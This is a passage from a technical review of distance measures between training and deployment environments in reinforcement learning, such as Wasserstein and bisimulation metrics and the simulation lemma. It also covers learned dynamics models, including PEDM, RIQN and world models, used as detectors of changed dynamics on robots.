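For the motor at 80 per cent strength and a command of 0.5, the Wasserstein distance between the next-position distributions in training and deployment is 0.1 at any noise level, including zero. The distance can also rank the gravity changes that KL divergence could not. For a falling body, the distance between the next speeds is the difference in speed gained over one control step. With a step of 0.02 seconds, that is 0.0002 metres per second when gravity changes from 9.80 to 9.81 metres per second squared, and 0.204 when it changes from 9.8 to 20.

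The Wasserstein distance depends on units. Recording a knee angle in degrees instead of radians multiplies it by about 57, while KL divergence stays the same. The Wasserstein distance also measures how large a change is, not how much evidence a monitor gets for it. With a noise of 0.001, a monitor can detect a shift of 0.1 in a single step. With a noise of 1, it needs about 1,000 steps to collect 5 nats of evidence for the same shift. The Wasserstein distance is 0.1 at both noise levels.

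### Adding the reward

Two states are bisimilar if they give the same reward for every action and lead with the same probabilities to states that are themselves bisimilar. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, which dates from a 2004 conference, turned this yes-or-no relation into a distance between states of one MDP. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, studied the version for two MDPs. For a state $s$ of the training environment and a state $u$ of the deployed one, it is

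$$d(s,u)=\max_a\Big\{|R_{\text{train}}(s,a)-R_{\text{deploy}}(u,a)|+\gamma\,W_1\big(P_{\text{train}}(\cdot\mid s,a),\,P_{\text{deploy}}(\cdot\mid u,a);\,d\big)\Big\}.$$

The distance $d$ appears on both sides because it is also the transport cost between next states. Moving probability between two states therefore has a high transport cost only if their rewards differ, now or later. As a result, the only unit left to choose is the unit of reward.

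A pair of two-state MDPs illustrates the calculation. A robot is either upright, with a reward of 1 per step, or fallen, with a reward of 0. Its only action is walking, and once it falls it stays down. It never falls in training, but in deployment it falls with probability 0.1 at each step. The discount factor is $\gamma=0.9$.

If the cost between upright and fallen is 1, the plain Wasserstein distance between the next-state distributions of the upright robot is 0.1. The KL divergence from deployment to training is infinite. For the bisimulation metric, start with the easy pairs:

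- Fallen against fallen: the rewards agree and nothing changes afterwards, so the distance is 0.
- Upright in training against fallen in deployment: the rewards differ by 1 on every step, so the distance $x$ satisfies $x=1+0.9x$, which gives $x=10$.
- Upright against upright: the rewards agree. The cheapest transport leaves 0.9 of the probability on upright and moves 0.1 from upright to fallen at a cost of 10 per unit. The distance $y$ satisfies $y=0.9\,(0.9y+0.1\times 10)$, which gives $y=4.74$.

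The expected return of an upright robot is 10 in training and 5.26 in deployment. The difference, 4.74, equals the distance. Tao and colleagues prove that the distance is never smaller than the difference between the two optimal values.

For larger MDPs, a program starts with $d=0$ everywhere and applies the formula repeatedly. In the example, the distance between the upright states is 0 after the first round, 0.09 after the second and 0.24 after the third. After $n$ rounds the error is at most $\gamma^n\bar R/(1-\gamma)$, where $\bar R$ is the largest difference in reward. Getting the error below 0.01 takes at most 66 rounds here, and would take at most 917 with $\gamma=0.99$.

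The maximum over actions can inflate the distance. Suppose the robot can also jump, which is safe in training but ends in a fall half the time in deployment. The distance between the upright states rises to 8.18, even for a policy that never jumps. For a fixed policy, Tao and colleagues therefore give a variant that averages the rewards and next-state probabilities over the policy's own actions. This variant bounds the difference in that policy's return, and for a robot that only walks it is again 4.74. It is better suited to monitoring a frozen agent, which gives data only on the actions the agent's policy takes.

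### Structural measures and measures of transfer

Most of these distances come from transfer learning, where an agent reuses what it learned in one task to learn another faster. Visús and colleagues divide the measures into two families. The first, which they call model-based, compares parts of the MDPs: transitions and rewards together, transitions alone, rewards alone, or the state and action sets. Bisimulation metrics use transitions and rewards together, while the KL divergence between kernels uses transitions alone.

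The other family, performance-based measures, compares the policies or value functions learned in the two tasks, or the benefit of transferring knowledge between them. A common measure of that benefit is the jumpstart, the gain in initial performance on the new task. Visús and colleagues regard the measured benefit as the best gauge of similarity, but it can be measured only after the transfer. For a frozen agent, the nearest equivalent is the drop in reward after deployment, which a monitor usually can't observe. Structural measures are available earlier, but Visús and colleagues knew of no guarantee that the most similar MDP is similar enough for transfer to help.

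Song, Gao and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring the Distance Between Finite Markov Decision Processes*, combined the distances between individual states into one distance between two MDPs. Their Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any state in either MDP to its closest counterpart in the other. Their Kantorovich distance spreads a weight of 1 evenly over the states of each MDP and solves the transport problem between the two sets of weights. They rejected a plain average over all pairs of states because it would be positive even for two identical MDPs.

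They illustrate the difference with two small mazes that are identical except for one cell, which is blocked in the second. That cell is 20 away from every state of the second maze, so the Hausdorff distance is 20. From the state distances they list, the Kantorovich distance is lower, at 8.75, because the cell carries only a quarter of the weight. Neither distance depends on how often a policy visits that cell.

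Computing the state distances takes most of the time, because each round requires solving a transport problem for every pair of states and every action. If both MDPs are deterministic, each transport problem reduces to looking up one number. Based on the running times that Song and colleagues derive, and ignoring constants, this makes each round about ten million times faster for two MDPs with 100 states each.

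In *An Automated Measure of MDP Similarity for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2014), Bou Ammar, Eaton and colleagues used samples instead of known models. They drew transitions $(s,a,s')$ uniformly from both tasks and trained a restricted Boltzmann machine, a two-layer network that learns to reconstruct its inputs, on those from the first task. The distance is the network's average error in reconstructing transitions from the second. They tested it on an inverted pendulum, a pole on a cart and a car that rocks its way up a hill, varying physical parameters such as damping and mass so that each system oscillated strongly, moderately or not at all. With 5,000 transitions per system, the distance from a strongly oscillating reference grouped the systems by type of motion and correlated with the jumpstart.

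The method works in continuous state spaces, but uniform sampling requires placing the machine in arbitrary states, and a deployed robot supplies only the states its policy visits. The measure's input contains no rewards, so two tasks with the same physics and opposite goals would get the same score, although Bou Ammar and colleagues describe the measure as covering different reward functions. The reconstruction error can also be nonzero when the two tasks are identical.

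### Two metrics with proofs

*A Cantor-Kantorovich Metric Between Markov Decision Processes with Application to Transfer Learning* (Banse, Renganathan and Jungers, 2024) compares whole trajectories. The Cantor distance between two state sequences is $2^{-k}$ if they first differ at position $k$, so an early difference adds more to the distance than a late one. The metric is the Wasserstein distance between the trajectory distributions of the two MDPs, each under a chosen policy, with the Cantor distance as the transport cost. In the walking example, the metric is 0.045 if both robots start upright.

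Computing the metric for trajectories of length $N$ underestimates the full value by at most $2^{-N}$, or 0.004 for $N=8$. Banse and colleagues prove a formula that extends the calculation one step at a time. The formula requires both kernels, and the number of trajectories to sum over grows quickly with $N$. A gridworld with 100 cells and four possible moves has up to 1.6 million trajectories of eight states.

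Their experiment used such a gridworld, where a move went in the chosen direction with probability one half. They trained agents in 100 other versions, with this probability anywhere between 0 and 1, and used what each agent had learned as the starting point in the original. When moves had been less reliable in training, the benefit correlated strongly with the distance. When they had been more reliable, the transfer always helped, however large the distance, because the best policy was the same.

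Tao and colleagues also prove that the bisimulation metric for two MDPs is symmetric and obeys a triangle inequality, so the distance from a simulator to the field is at most the distance from the simulator to a test rig plus the distance from the rig to the field. They use the metric to bound regret, the return lost by using a transferred policy instead of the best one for the new environment. If both MDPs have the same states and the policy was optimal in training, the regret is at most $\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\max_s d(s,s)$. For the walking robot this bound is 94.7, although no return can exceed 10, and the actual regret is 0 because walking is the robot's only action.

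The regret bound held in every trial on random MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions, with 100 trials for each discount factor. The earlier measure of Song and colleagues was sometimes smaller than the actual regret.

Estimating the metric from samples alone takes a lot of data. Tao and colleagues give a formula for how many samples of each state-action pair are enough. The result is about 6 million for 20 states, rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma=0.9$, an error of at most 1 and 95 per cent confidence. Their proof applies the confidence level to one transition probability at a time, and covering all of them at once takes about three times as many samples. The number is a worst case, but it grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^4$, so raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 increases it more than ten-thousandfold.

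*A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (2025), by the same researchers, gives a procedure that needs less computation when the simulator is known and the real system can only be sampled. The procedure keeps the states with enough samples, estimates their rewards and transitions, adds every simulator state reachable from them, and iterates on this smaller set.

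One study tested a bisimulation distance on a wireless network that served a camera, a gaming laptop and a smartphone. The researchers built hundreds of candidate simulators from operational data, trained an agent in each, and ran the agents on the real network. The loss in throughput rose roughly linearly with the simulator's bisimulation distance from the network. A distance based on one-step transition probabilities also rose with the loss but separated good simulators from bad ones less well. This is the best evidence here that a bisimulation distance can predict harm on real equipment, though the study compared simulators of one network and did not test faults that develop during operation.

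| Distance | Access it needs | Includes reward? | What its designers prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Both kernels and reward functions | Yes | The state distances exist and are unique |
| Bou Ammar and colleagues | Uniform samples from both environments | No | Nothing; the support is experimental |
| Banse and colleagues | Both kernels and a policy for each | No | A bound on the error of a finite horizon |
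| Tao and colleagues | Both models, or one model and samples with rewards | Yes | Bounds on optimal value, regret and sample size |

### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma is the standard way to bound how much return the policy could lose when a monitor has only an estimate of the difference between the kernels. It uses the total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_{s'}|P(s')-Q(s')|$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same event.

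Suppose the reward function is unchanged and lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$. Let $V_{\text{train}}(s)$ and $V_{\text{deploy}}(s)$ be the policy's expected returns from state $s$. Rewards cancel in their difference, which leaves two parts:

$$V_{\text{train}}-V_{\text{deploy}}=\gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{train}}}-\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{deploy}}}\big)[V_{\text{train}}]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{deploy}}}\big[V_{\text{train}}-V_{\text{deploy}}\big].$$

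The first part is the cost of one step under the wrong kernel. Values lie between 0 and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so it is at most $\gamma\,\mathrm{TV}\,R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The second part is $\gamma$ times the same difference one step later. If $\Delta$ is the largest difference over all states and TV the largest total variation over all state-action pairs, then $\Delta\le\gamma\,\mathrm{TV}\,R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)+\gamma\Delta$, and hence

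$$\Delta\le\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathrm{TV}.$$

Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, converts a KL divergence into a total variation. The motor at 80 per cent strength produced 0.5 nats at a command of 0.5, so TV is at most 0.5. With $\gamma=0.99$, the loss of return is at most

$$\frac{0.99\times 0.5}{0.01^2}\,R_{\max}=4{,}950\,R_{\max}.$$

The largest possible return is $100\,R_{\max}$, so the bound says nothing.

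Using the exact total variation for this motor, 0.38, still gives a bound of about $3{,}790\,R_{\max}$, so Pinsker's inequality is not the main reason the bound is so large. Averaging over the deployed occupancy instead of taking the worst state-action pair is valid and tightens the bound more. But a joint that only holds its position, at 0.0078 nats per step, still gets a bound of about $618\,R_{\max}$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the bound drops below the largest possible return only when the KL divergence is under about 0.0002 nats. The spurious divergence in the HalfCheetah example was about a thousand times that threshold.

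A tighter calculation bounds the loss by $\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}-\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma(1-\mathrm{TV})}$, because two trajectories can stay together with probability $1-\mathrm{TV}$ at each step. For a TV of 0.5 this is $98\,R_{\max}$. No bound that uses only TV can be better, since a walking robot that never falls in training but falls with probability 0.5 at each step in deployment loses exactly that much. To estimate the loss more precisely, an engineer has to know which next states have become more likely.

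### Distance and harm

Two shifts with the same distance can reduce return by very different amounts. Suppose the walking robot falls with probability 0.001 per step in training and 0.1275 in deployment, with $\gamma=0.99$. The KL divergence is 0.5 nats, the same as for the weak motor at a command of 0.5. The higher fall rate cuts the return from 91 to 7.3, while the weak motor might only make the joint reach its target a few steps later. Even a rise in the fall rate from 0.001 to 0.01, with a KL divergence of 0.014 nats, cuts the return from 91 to 50.

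A distance can also be small because it gives less weight to failures that happen later. If every deployed run matches training until the twentieth position, where the robot drives off the edge because a bridge is missing, the Cantor-Kantorovich distance is less than one millionth.

Matching states or actions can make the distance between two environments zero even when the trained policy fails in deployment. Suppose a charger moves from room A to room B after training, and the robot can stay or switch rooms but observes only the room's name. Both distances of Song and colleagues are zero, because each room in training has an exact counterpart in deployment under the other name. The frozen policy still goes to room A and stays there without charging.

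A similar problem affects the later definition of the bisimulation metric by Tao and colleagues, which can match different actions with each other in order to compare MDPs with different action sets. For example, suppose a vehicle earns 1 per step on its track and nothing once it has left. The command "left" keeps it on the track and "right" takes it off, until a technician crosses two cables and swaps the commands. The later metric pairs each command with its opposite and gives a distance of zero. The earlier definition compares each command with itself and gives 99, which is exactly the return the frozen policy loses with $\gamma=0.99$. Tao and colleagues include a term for mismatched commands in their general regret bound, but drop it when the best matching pairs each command with itself. They say this is typically the case when the action sets are the same, but it is not the case after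 the cables are crossed.

A large distance between two environments can be harmless. Suppose a robot's state includes a room temperature that affects neither its movement nor its reward, and the temperature rises by 20 degrees. The Wasserstein distance in degrees is 20, and the KL divergence is infinite if the temperature readings have no noise. The bisimulation metric is zero, and the best achievable return is unchanged. The policy network may still respond badly to the unfamiliar temperature. The variant of the bisimulation metric for a fixed policy includes that response, but computing it requires evaluating the policy at the new temperature.

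All the bounds on return concern the reward the designers wrote. Haider and colleagues' robot arm sometimes dropped its heavy box and still reached the target. If the reward counts only reaching the target, the bisimulation distance can be zero even when the arm drops the box.

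## Prediction error of a learned dynamics model

Most distances between decision processes require the transition kernels of both, and those that bound return also require rewards. A monitor on a working robot usually has access to neither the kernels nor the rewards, but it does have access to a training record. Without needing examples of faults, engineers can fit a dynamics model to that record and use the model's prediction error to score how much the deployed environment differs from the training one.

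### What the score measures

Let $q(s'\mid s,a)$ be the probability that the dynamics model gives to the next state. A natural score for a transition is its negative log-likelihood, $-\log q(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$. Its average over the next states that the deployed environment produces at one state-action pair is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_{\text{deploy}}}\big[-\log q(s'\mid s,a)\big] = H(P_{\text{deploy}}) + \mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{deploy}}\,\|\,q),$$

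where $H(P)=-\mathbb{E}_{P}[\log P]$ is the entropy, a measure of how random the next state is. The KL term compares the deployed environment with the fitted model, but the monitor is supposed to compare it with the training environment. Adding and subtracting $\log P_{\text{train}}$ splits the term in two:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{deploy}}\,\|\,q) = \mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{deploy}}\,\|\,P_{\text{train}}) + \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{deploy}}}\left[\log\frac{P_{\text{train}}}{q}\right].$$

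The average negative log-likelihood is the sum of the environment's randomness, its difference from training, and a term for the model's errors. The monitor is meant to detect only the difference from training. Squared error has the same problem, because if the model always predicts Gaussian noise of the same size, the negative log-likelihood is the squared error times one constant, plus another constant.

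A drop in the randomness term can hide a real change in the dynamics. Suppose a joint's next position in training is the predicted position plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the model is perfect. A technician then fits a smoother bearing slightly off centre. The standard deviation of the noise falls to 0.05, and the joint lands 0.05 past the predicted position on average.

| Average per step | Old bearing | New bearing |
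|---|---|---|
| Entropy (nats) | −0.88 | −1.58 |
| KL divergence from the training kernel (nats) | 0 | 0.44 |
| Negative log-likelihood (nats) | −0.88 | −1.13 |
| Squared error | 0.010 | 0.005 |

The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative. A divergence of 0.44 nats gives 5 nats of evidence in about a dozen steps. But both scores fall, and the AUROC of the squared error is 0.41, so an alarm set to go off at large errors would go off less often after the change than before it.

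Keeping the sign of the error solves this case. Over 100 steps, the average signed error of the old bearing has a standard deviation of 0.01, so a shift of 0.05 is easy to see. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System* (Gardille and Ahmad, 2024), an early two-page proposal, describes a detector that captures the bias of a transition model under subtle changes in dynamics. It includes preliminary tests in CARLA, a driving simulator.

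Randomness can also raise the score when nothing has changed, as on the icy cell of the gridworld. The same problem arises when researchers encourage exploration by rewarding agents for finding unpredictable situations. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes "noise-staring", in which an agent keeps returning to a source of random noise because its predictions there never improve. One remedy is to train a network to guess the action from the states before and after it, and to measure errors in that network's internal features. These features mainly represent what the agent can control, so a monitor that used them would ignore random flicker in the background but might also miss a new crosswind.

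### Recurrent predictors

In 2021, Danesh and Fern built one of the first detectors of this kind for RL. Their recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN) uses a memory of past readings to produce random samples of the next one, with a separate network for each reading. To predict several steps ahead, it uses its own samples as inputs. Small errors would build up this way, so they train it on a mix of real readings and its own predictions. Five such networks produce eight samples each, and the score is the average absolute distance between the 40 samples and the observed reading.

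The samples represent the environment's randomness, but averaging their distances from the observation makes the score depend on that randomness again. In the bearing example, the average distance between a perfect model's samples and the observed position falls from 0.113 to 0.098 after the change.

RIQN does not take actions as input. In principle, this loses no information if the policy is frozen and always picks the same action for the same readings. But the network has to learn the policy's behaviour along with the physics, so it becomes obsolete when a new policy is installed, even if the robot is the same.

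Danesh and Fern recorded 10,000 fault-free runs in each of seven simulated tasks and tested RIQN on four kinds of sensor fault and four kinds of changed dynamics. Its AUROC on sensor faults was at least 0.98 in six of the seven tasks, and 0.74 on Walker2D, a two-legged robot. On changed dynamics it was 0.78 to 0.87. Replacing RIQN's memory with a fixed window of recent readings lowered the average AUROC from 0.89 to 0.78 on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, and from 0.87 to 0.80 on the four-legged Ant. Using one network instead of five lowered the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.08.

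They also varied how far ahead the model predicts. A slowly drifting sensor is hard to detect one step ahead because the drift affects both the model's input and the reading it predicts. If the drift is 0.001 per step, a one-step prediction is off by about 0.001 and a 20-step prediction by about 0.02. Longer horizons improved the detection of drift, worsened the detection of sensors stuck at zero, and had little effect on the detection of changed dynamics, where one step was slightly better. A longer horizon also adds delay, since the monitor has to wait for the predicted moment to arrive.

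### The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model

The detector that Haider and colleagues proposed in 2023 is the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM). It predicts only one step ahead, because learned models are usually accurate over short horizons and much worse over long ones. It works as follows:

1. Run the finished policy in the training environment and record its transitions. Set some aside to choose a threshold.
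2. Draw five data sets from the rest by sampling transitions with replacement, and train a neural network on each from a different random start. Given a state and an action, each network outputs a mean and a variance for every reading of the next state.
3. At each step of deployment, draw 200 samples from each network's Gaussian distribution, which gives 1,000 possible next states.
4. Compute the squared error between each sample and the observed next state, averaged over the readings. The score is the smallest of the 1,000 errors.

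The predicted variances represent aleatoric uncertainty, and the differences between the five networks represent epistemic uncertainty. Taking the smallest error means that one accurate sample is enough for the transition to count as normal.

Suppose there is one reading, and all five networks correctly predict a standard deviation of 0.1. The 1,000 samples reach about 0.32 on either side of the mean. The distance to the nearest sample is typically about 0.0001 for an observation at the mean, 0.01 for one 0.3 away from the mean, and 0.18 for one 0.5 away. The smallest error, unlike the average error, is therefore close to zero for nearly every outcome that was possible in training, which removes much of the randomness from the score. The effect is weaker with more readings. With 17 independent readings, even the nearest sample has a squared error of roughly 0.6 times the noise variance per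 reading.

The smallest error also misses changes that keep the next position inside the cloud of samples. With the new bearing, almost every next position falls among the samples. The same is true of the motor at 80 per cent strength with a command of 0.5, which shifts the position by one standard deviation. In both cases, the score on a single reading hardly changes. If the noise were very small, a shift of the same distance would fall outside the cloud and be easy to detect. Physics simulators often have almost no noise, so tests in them may overstate how well PEDM would work on a machine with noisy sensors.

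#### The 2023 tests

Haider and colleagues used four tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo: Cartpole, HalfCheetah, Reacher (an arm moves to a target) and Pusher (an arm pushes an object). They trained a policy for each with TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, then recorded 50 fault-free episodes and used 45 of them to fit the detectors. They then disturbed the environment in one of five ways: multiplying the masses of all body parts, multiplying the action, adding a constant to it, adding random noise to it, or applying an external force to one body part. They ran 100 episodes for each type of disturbance, which began at a random step and lasted until the end of the episode.

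The table gives the average AUROC for severe disturbances, with the average for minor ones in brackets. KNN measures the distance to the nearest recorded states. An isolation forest scores a state by how few random cuts separate it from the rest of the data. LSTM is a recurrent network that predicts the next state. A plus sign marks a version that also receives the action.

| Detector | Cartpole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
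|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian density | 0.39 (0.27) | 0.69 (0.48) | 0.58 (0.23) | 0.50 (0.43) |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.48 (0.25) | 0.75 (0.47) | 0.71 (0.32) | 0.66 (0.42) |
| Isolation forest | 0.42 (0.23) | 0.76 (0.47) | 0.57 (0.25) | 0.49 (0.39) |
| KNN | 0.49 (0.27) | 0.92 (0.50) | 0.80 (0.44) | 0.78 (0.60) |
| KNN+ | 0.65 (0.29) | 0.93 (0.50) | 0.81 (0.44) | 0.76 (0.55) |
| LSTM | 0.55 (0.35) | 0.84 (0.49) | 0.59 (0.29) | 0.55 (0.31) |
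| LSTM+ | 0.64 (0.30) | 0.84 (0.50) | 0.68 (0.27) | 0.57 (0.31) |
| RIQN | 0.55 (0.46) | 0.67 (0.47) | 0.42 (0.25) | 0.46 (0.40) |
| PEDM | 0.96 (0.55) | 0.93 (0.53) | 0.85 (0.58) | 0.90 (0.47) |

PEDM was best or tied for best on every task with severe disturbances. Its lead was largest on Cartpole, where the policy corrected the disturbance and kept the cart in familiar states. KNN+ did equally well on HalfCheetah, which makes sense because it is also a crude dynamics model: it compares the current state, action and next state, as a unit, with recorded transitions.

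PEDM performed close to chance on minor disturbances, which Haider and colleagues consider acceptable because the policy's reward hardly changed. The other detectors often did much worse than chance on Cartpole and Pusher, which they attribute to the rare states of the start-up phase. The same effect lowers the baselines' scores on severe disturbances, so part of PEDM's lead comes from comparing steps within the same episode. Mittag and colleagues later re-tested PEDM with matched-time scoring.

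When Haider and colleagues gradually increased the force on Reacher's forearm, PEDM's AUROC was already high while the loss of reward was still small. This makes PEDM useful as an early warning, though they show it for only one task and one disturbance.

PEDM also reacts to faulty sensors, which the 2023 definition of OOD excludes. On Danesh and Fern's sensor faults, its average AUROC was higher than RIQN's published figure in three of the seven tasks and lower in four. This comparison is uncertain because Haider and colleagues could not reproduce RIQN's original results. PEDM's AUROC was almost perfect on strong random noise, but on sensor drift it was only 0.57 in Cartpole and 0.65 in HalfCheetah. Haider and colleagues note that drift affected the policy's reward least. Danesh and Fern's results suggest that the scores may also be low because a one-step model has trouble detecting slow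 drift.

#### Why the smallest error worked best

They tried three other ways to turn the same networks' predictions into a score: the likelihood of the observed state, the probability of a state at least as extreme, and the variance of the samples.

| Score | Cartpole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the samples | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Likelihood | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
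| Tail probability | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Smallest sampled error | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Variance did worst on every task. Haider and colleagues conjecture that the five networks often make the same wrong prediction with high confidence. Another, simpler reason is that the variance, like the agent's own uncertainty, does not depend on the next state that actually occurs, so a weak motor does not change it in familiar states. The better results on HalfCheetah and Pusher are probably due to disturbances that pushed the robot into unfamiliar states.

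The advantage of the smallest error over likelihood grew with the number of readings, from 0.01 on Cartpole to 0.09 on HalfCheetah. Haider and colleagues attribute this to the fact that, in many dimensions, typical samples do not lie where the density is highest. Poorly estimated variances may also contribute. If a network predicts a standard deviation of 0.001 for a reading whose healthy error is 0.005, that reading adds 12.5 nats to the negative log-likelihood, enough to outweigh the other readings, but only 0.000025 to the sum of squared errors. The smallest error is therefore less sensitive to overconfident networks, but it is also less sensitive to faults that appear only in a reading with a small range. Rescaling the readings reduces that problem.

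Haider and colleagues also found that the smallest error across the samples worked better than the mean, median or largest error in all their scenarios. More samples are not always better, because in theory a very large number would bring the smallest error close to zero even for abnormal transitions, though they did not see this with 200 samples per network. In a test on HalfCheetah with an external force, they compared single networks with ensembles, and networks that predict a variance with ones that do not. The results supported using an ensemble of networks that predict a variance, as PEDM does.

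PEDM scores each transition separately, so it can miss a change that appears only in the relation between errors. For example, a slowly varying outside force could make each error strongly correlated with the previous one without changing the distribution of the errors. Each score would look normal, although 100 steps would be enough to measure the correlation. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, argue that detectors based on prediction error cannot capture correlations across several steps, and their own detector uses statistics of whole windows instead. This criticism is fair for PEDM but too strong for prediction-error detectors in general, since RIQN has a memory and a monitor can also test a sequence of prediction errors for correlation.

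### World models as detectors

Some agents already have a dynamics model from training. DreamerV3, a widely used algorithm, trains its policy mostly on trajectories generated by a learned world model, which engineers normally discard after training. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2025) keeps the model and uses it as a monitor. At each step the model predicts the next 16 steps, including the agent's actions. The score is the average absolute difference between the predicted and observed readings. The paper also computes a similar error for the reward.

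One study changed simulated robots in the middle of a run. After a 50 per cent increase in gravity, a walking figure fell repeatedly, and the model's prediction error rose with each fall. Another test tripled the gear ratio of a robot arm's elbow while the arm was holding a ball at its target, and the error rose from about 0.4 to about 1.0. However, the error had already peaked at about 1.5 earlier in the same run, when the healthy arm picked up the ball. A fixed threshold on this error alone, set high enough to avoid a false alarm during the pick-up, would have missed the fault.

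They also flew a 600-gram quadcopter around a square, in simulation and in reality, and disturbed it in flight, in the real case by hitting it with a broomstick. In simulation, the error stayed below 0.25 until the disturbance and then rose above 0.5. The real flight also showed a clear peak, but the error was higher and more variable throughout, and the predicted vertical speed never matched the real one. The model was learned from an imperfect simulation of the quadcopter, so the higher error correctly reflected a difference between the real environment and training. But this is a nuisance for an engineer who only wants to know whether something has just hit the craft.

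*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) uses the same kind of error to start retraining the agent. When Domberg and Schildbach moved a model car from simulation to a real track, the prediction error rose immediately, and the reward dropped soon afterwards. They later put socks on the rear wheels to reduce friction, and the car sometimes spun in corners and lost about 20 per cent of its reward. The average error barely moved, although the error for one reading, the car's angular velocity, rose sharply. If 20 readings normally have equal errors and one of those errors triples, the average rises by only 10 per cent. In 2025, Domberg and Schildbach had recommended that engineers also monitor single readings or small groups of readings.

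Both papers assume that the policy cannot handle situations where the world model's prediction error is large, because the policy and the model learned from the same data. This assumption is plausible for unfamiliar states but less reliable for changed dynamics, since a policy can cope with a change that raises the prediction error, as on Cartpole.

World models for camera images also require choosing where to measure the error. Besides their KL score, Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the average pixel difference between two images drawn by the world model, one from its prediction and one after it has received the real camera image. This score usually did worse than the KL score. On a simulated humanoid with noise added, its AUROC was about 0.37, while the KL score's was 0.76 for weak noise and at least 0.99 for strong noise. Averaging over pixels gives little weight to small objects, even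 important ones.

The type of world model also mattered. On the same three altered versions of the game Freeway, the KL score reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 with the recurrent model DreamerV2 but only 0.68 to 0.88 with a transformer-based model. Zollicoffer and colleagues link the transformer's slower detection to states that its training had covered poorly.

#### Errors in compressed representations

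Many recent world models predict a compressed representation of an image instead of its pixels. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tests whether errors in predicting such representations indicate physically impossible events. It uses V-JEPA2, a model trained on videos to predict hidden parts in compressed form. In the simulated clips, a ball falls towards either a solid platform or a gap, then either stops at that height or keeps falling. Stopping is physically possible only on the platform, and falling further is possible only through the gap.

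V-JEPA2's average error was higher for stopping in both settings, so it was higher for a ball that stopped normally on a platform than for one that passed through the platform. A threshold chosen on separate clips flagged about 69 per cent of the possible events as impossible, including every normal stop on the platform. With possible and impossible events weighted equally, accuracy was 53.9 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

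Other tests by Hristov and colleagues are consistent with this. Repeating a single frame throughout a clip raised the average error, but shifting the colours of a whole clip lowered it. A robot monitor with these properties might detect a frozen camera and become less sensitive when the lighting changes. However, three world models that take actions as input all had higher errors when given the wrong actions with the same observed outcome, which is some evidence that their errors can reveal motor faults. V-JEPA2 receives no actions, and the ball clips did not come from a trained agent, so its poor result does not apply directly to a model fitted to one robot.

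A large error in the representation can also have little effect on the choice of actions. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, compared many possible action sequences from the same starting point and split the model's error into a part common to all sequences and a part that differs between them. The common part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task, but in six of the 16, correcting only the part that differs improved the ranking of actions more than correcting the common part. A constant offset in the predicted position can leave the best action unchanged, whereas a weak motor changes what each action does. A monitor that reports only total error cannot distinguish these cases.

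*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) describes a detector for robots trained on expert demonstrations. It scores a window of recent observations and actions and sets its alarm threshold from successful runs. Because it looks for departures from successful behaviour, it can raise an alarm about a clumsy run even when the environment has not changed. *FARM* (2026) trains a small model to detect signs of failure in the internal states of a frozen robotic world model, instead of using prediction error. This could avoid many irrelevant prediction errors, but if the small model learns from past failures, it may miss new kinds of failure.

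### A changed environment or a poor model

A high prediction error can mean that the environment has changed or that the model was never accurate at that point. Mittag and colleagues note that a large error may reflect a transition that is hard to predict or an action whose effects are hard to learn. Collecting more data from the healthy system can correct an inaccurate model, but it won't fix a physical fault such as a weak motor.

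A poor model can also hide a fault. Suppose the joint moves by its command $a$ in training and by $0.8a$ with the weak motor, with noise of 0.1 in both cases, and the trained model is slightly wrong and predicts a movement of $0.9a$. At a command of 0.5, the healthy joint moves 0.05 farther than predicted on average, and the faulty one moves 0.05 less than predicted. The expected squared error is 0.0125 in both cases, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. The change in dynamics adds 0.5 nats to the average negative log-likelihood in deployment, but the model's error subtracts 0.375 nats there and adds 0.125 nats in training, so the totals are equal.

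The reverse case, in which the model predicts poorly although the dynamics haven't changed, is more common in practice. The model learns from runs of a finished policy, which seldom makes mistakes. For example, PEDM's Cartpole data has 9,000 transitions (45 episodes of 200 steps), and the pole is close to upright in most of them. If someone nudges the pole to an angle that is rare in this data, the prediction may be poor even though gravity and the motor are unchanged. The world model that Zollicoffer and colleagues trained from only one side of a door is another example.

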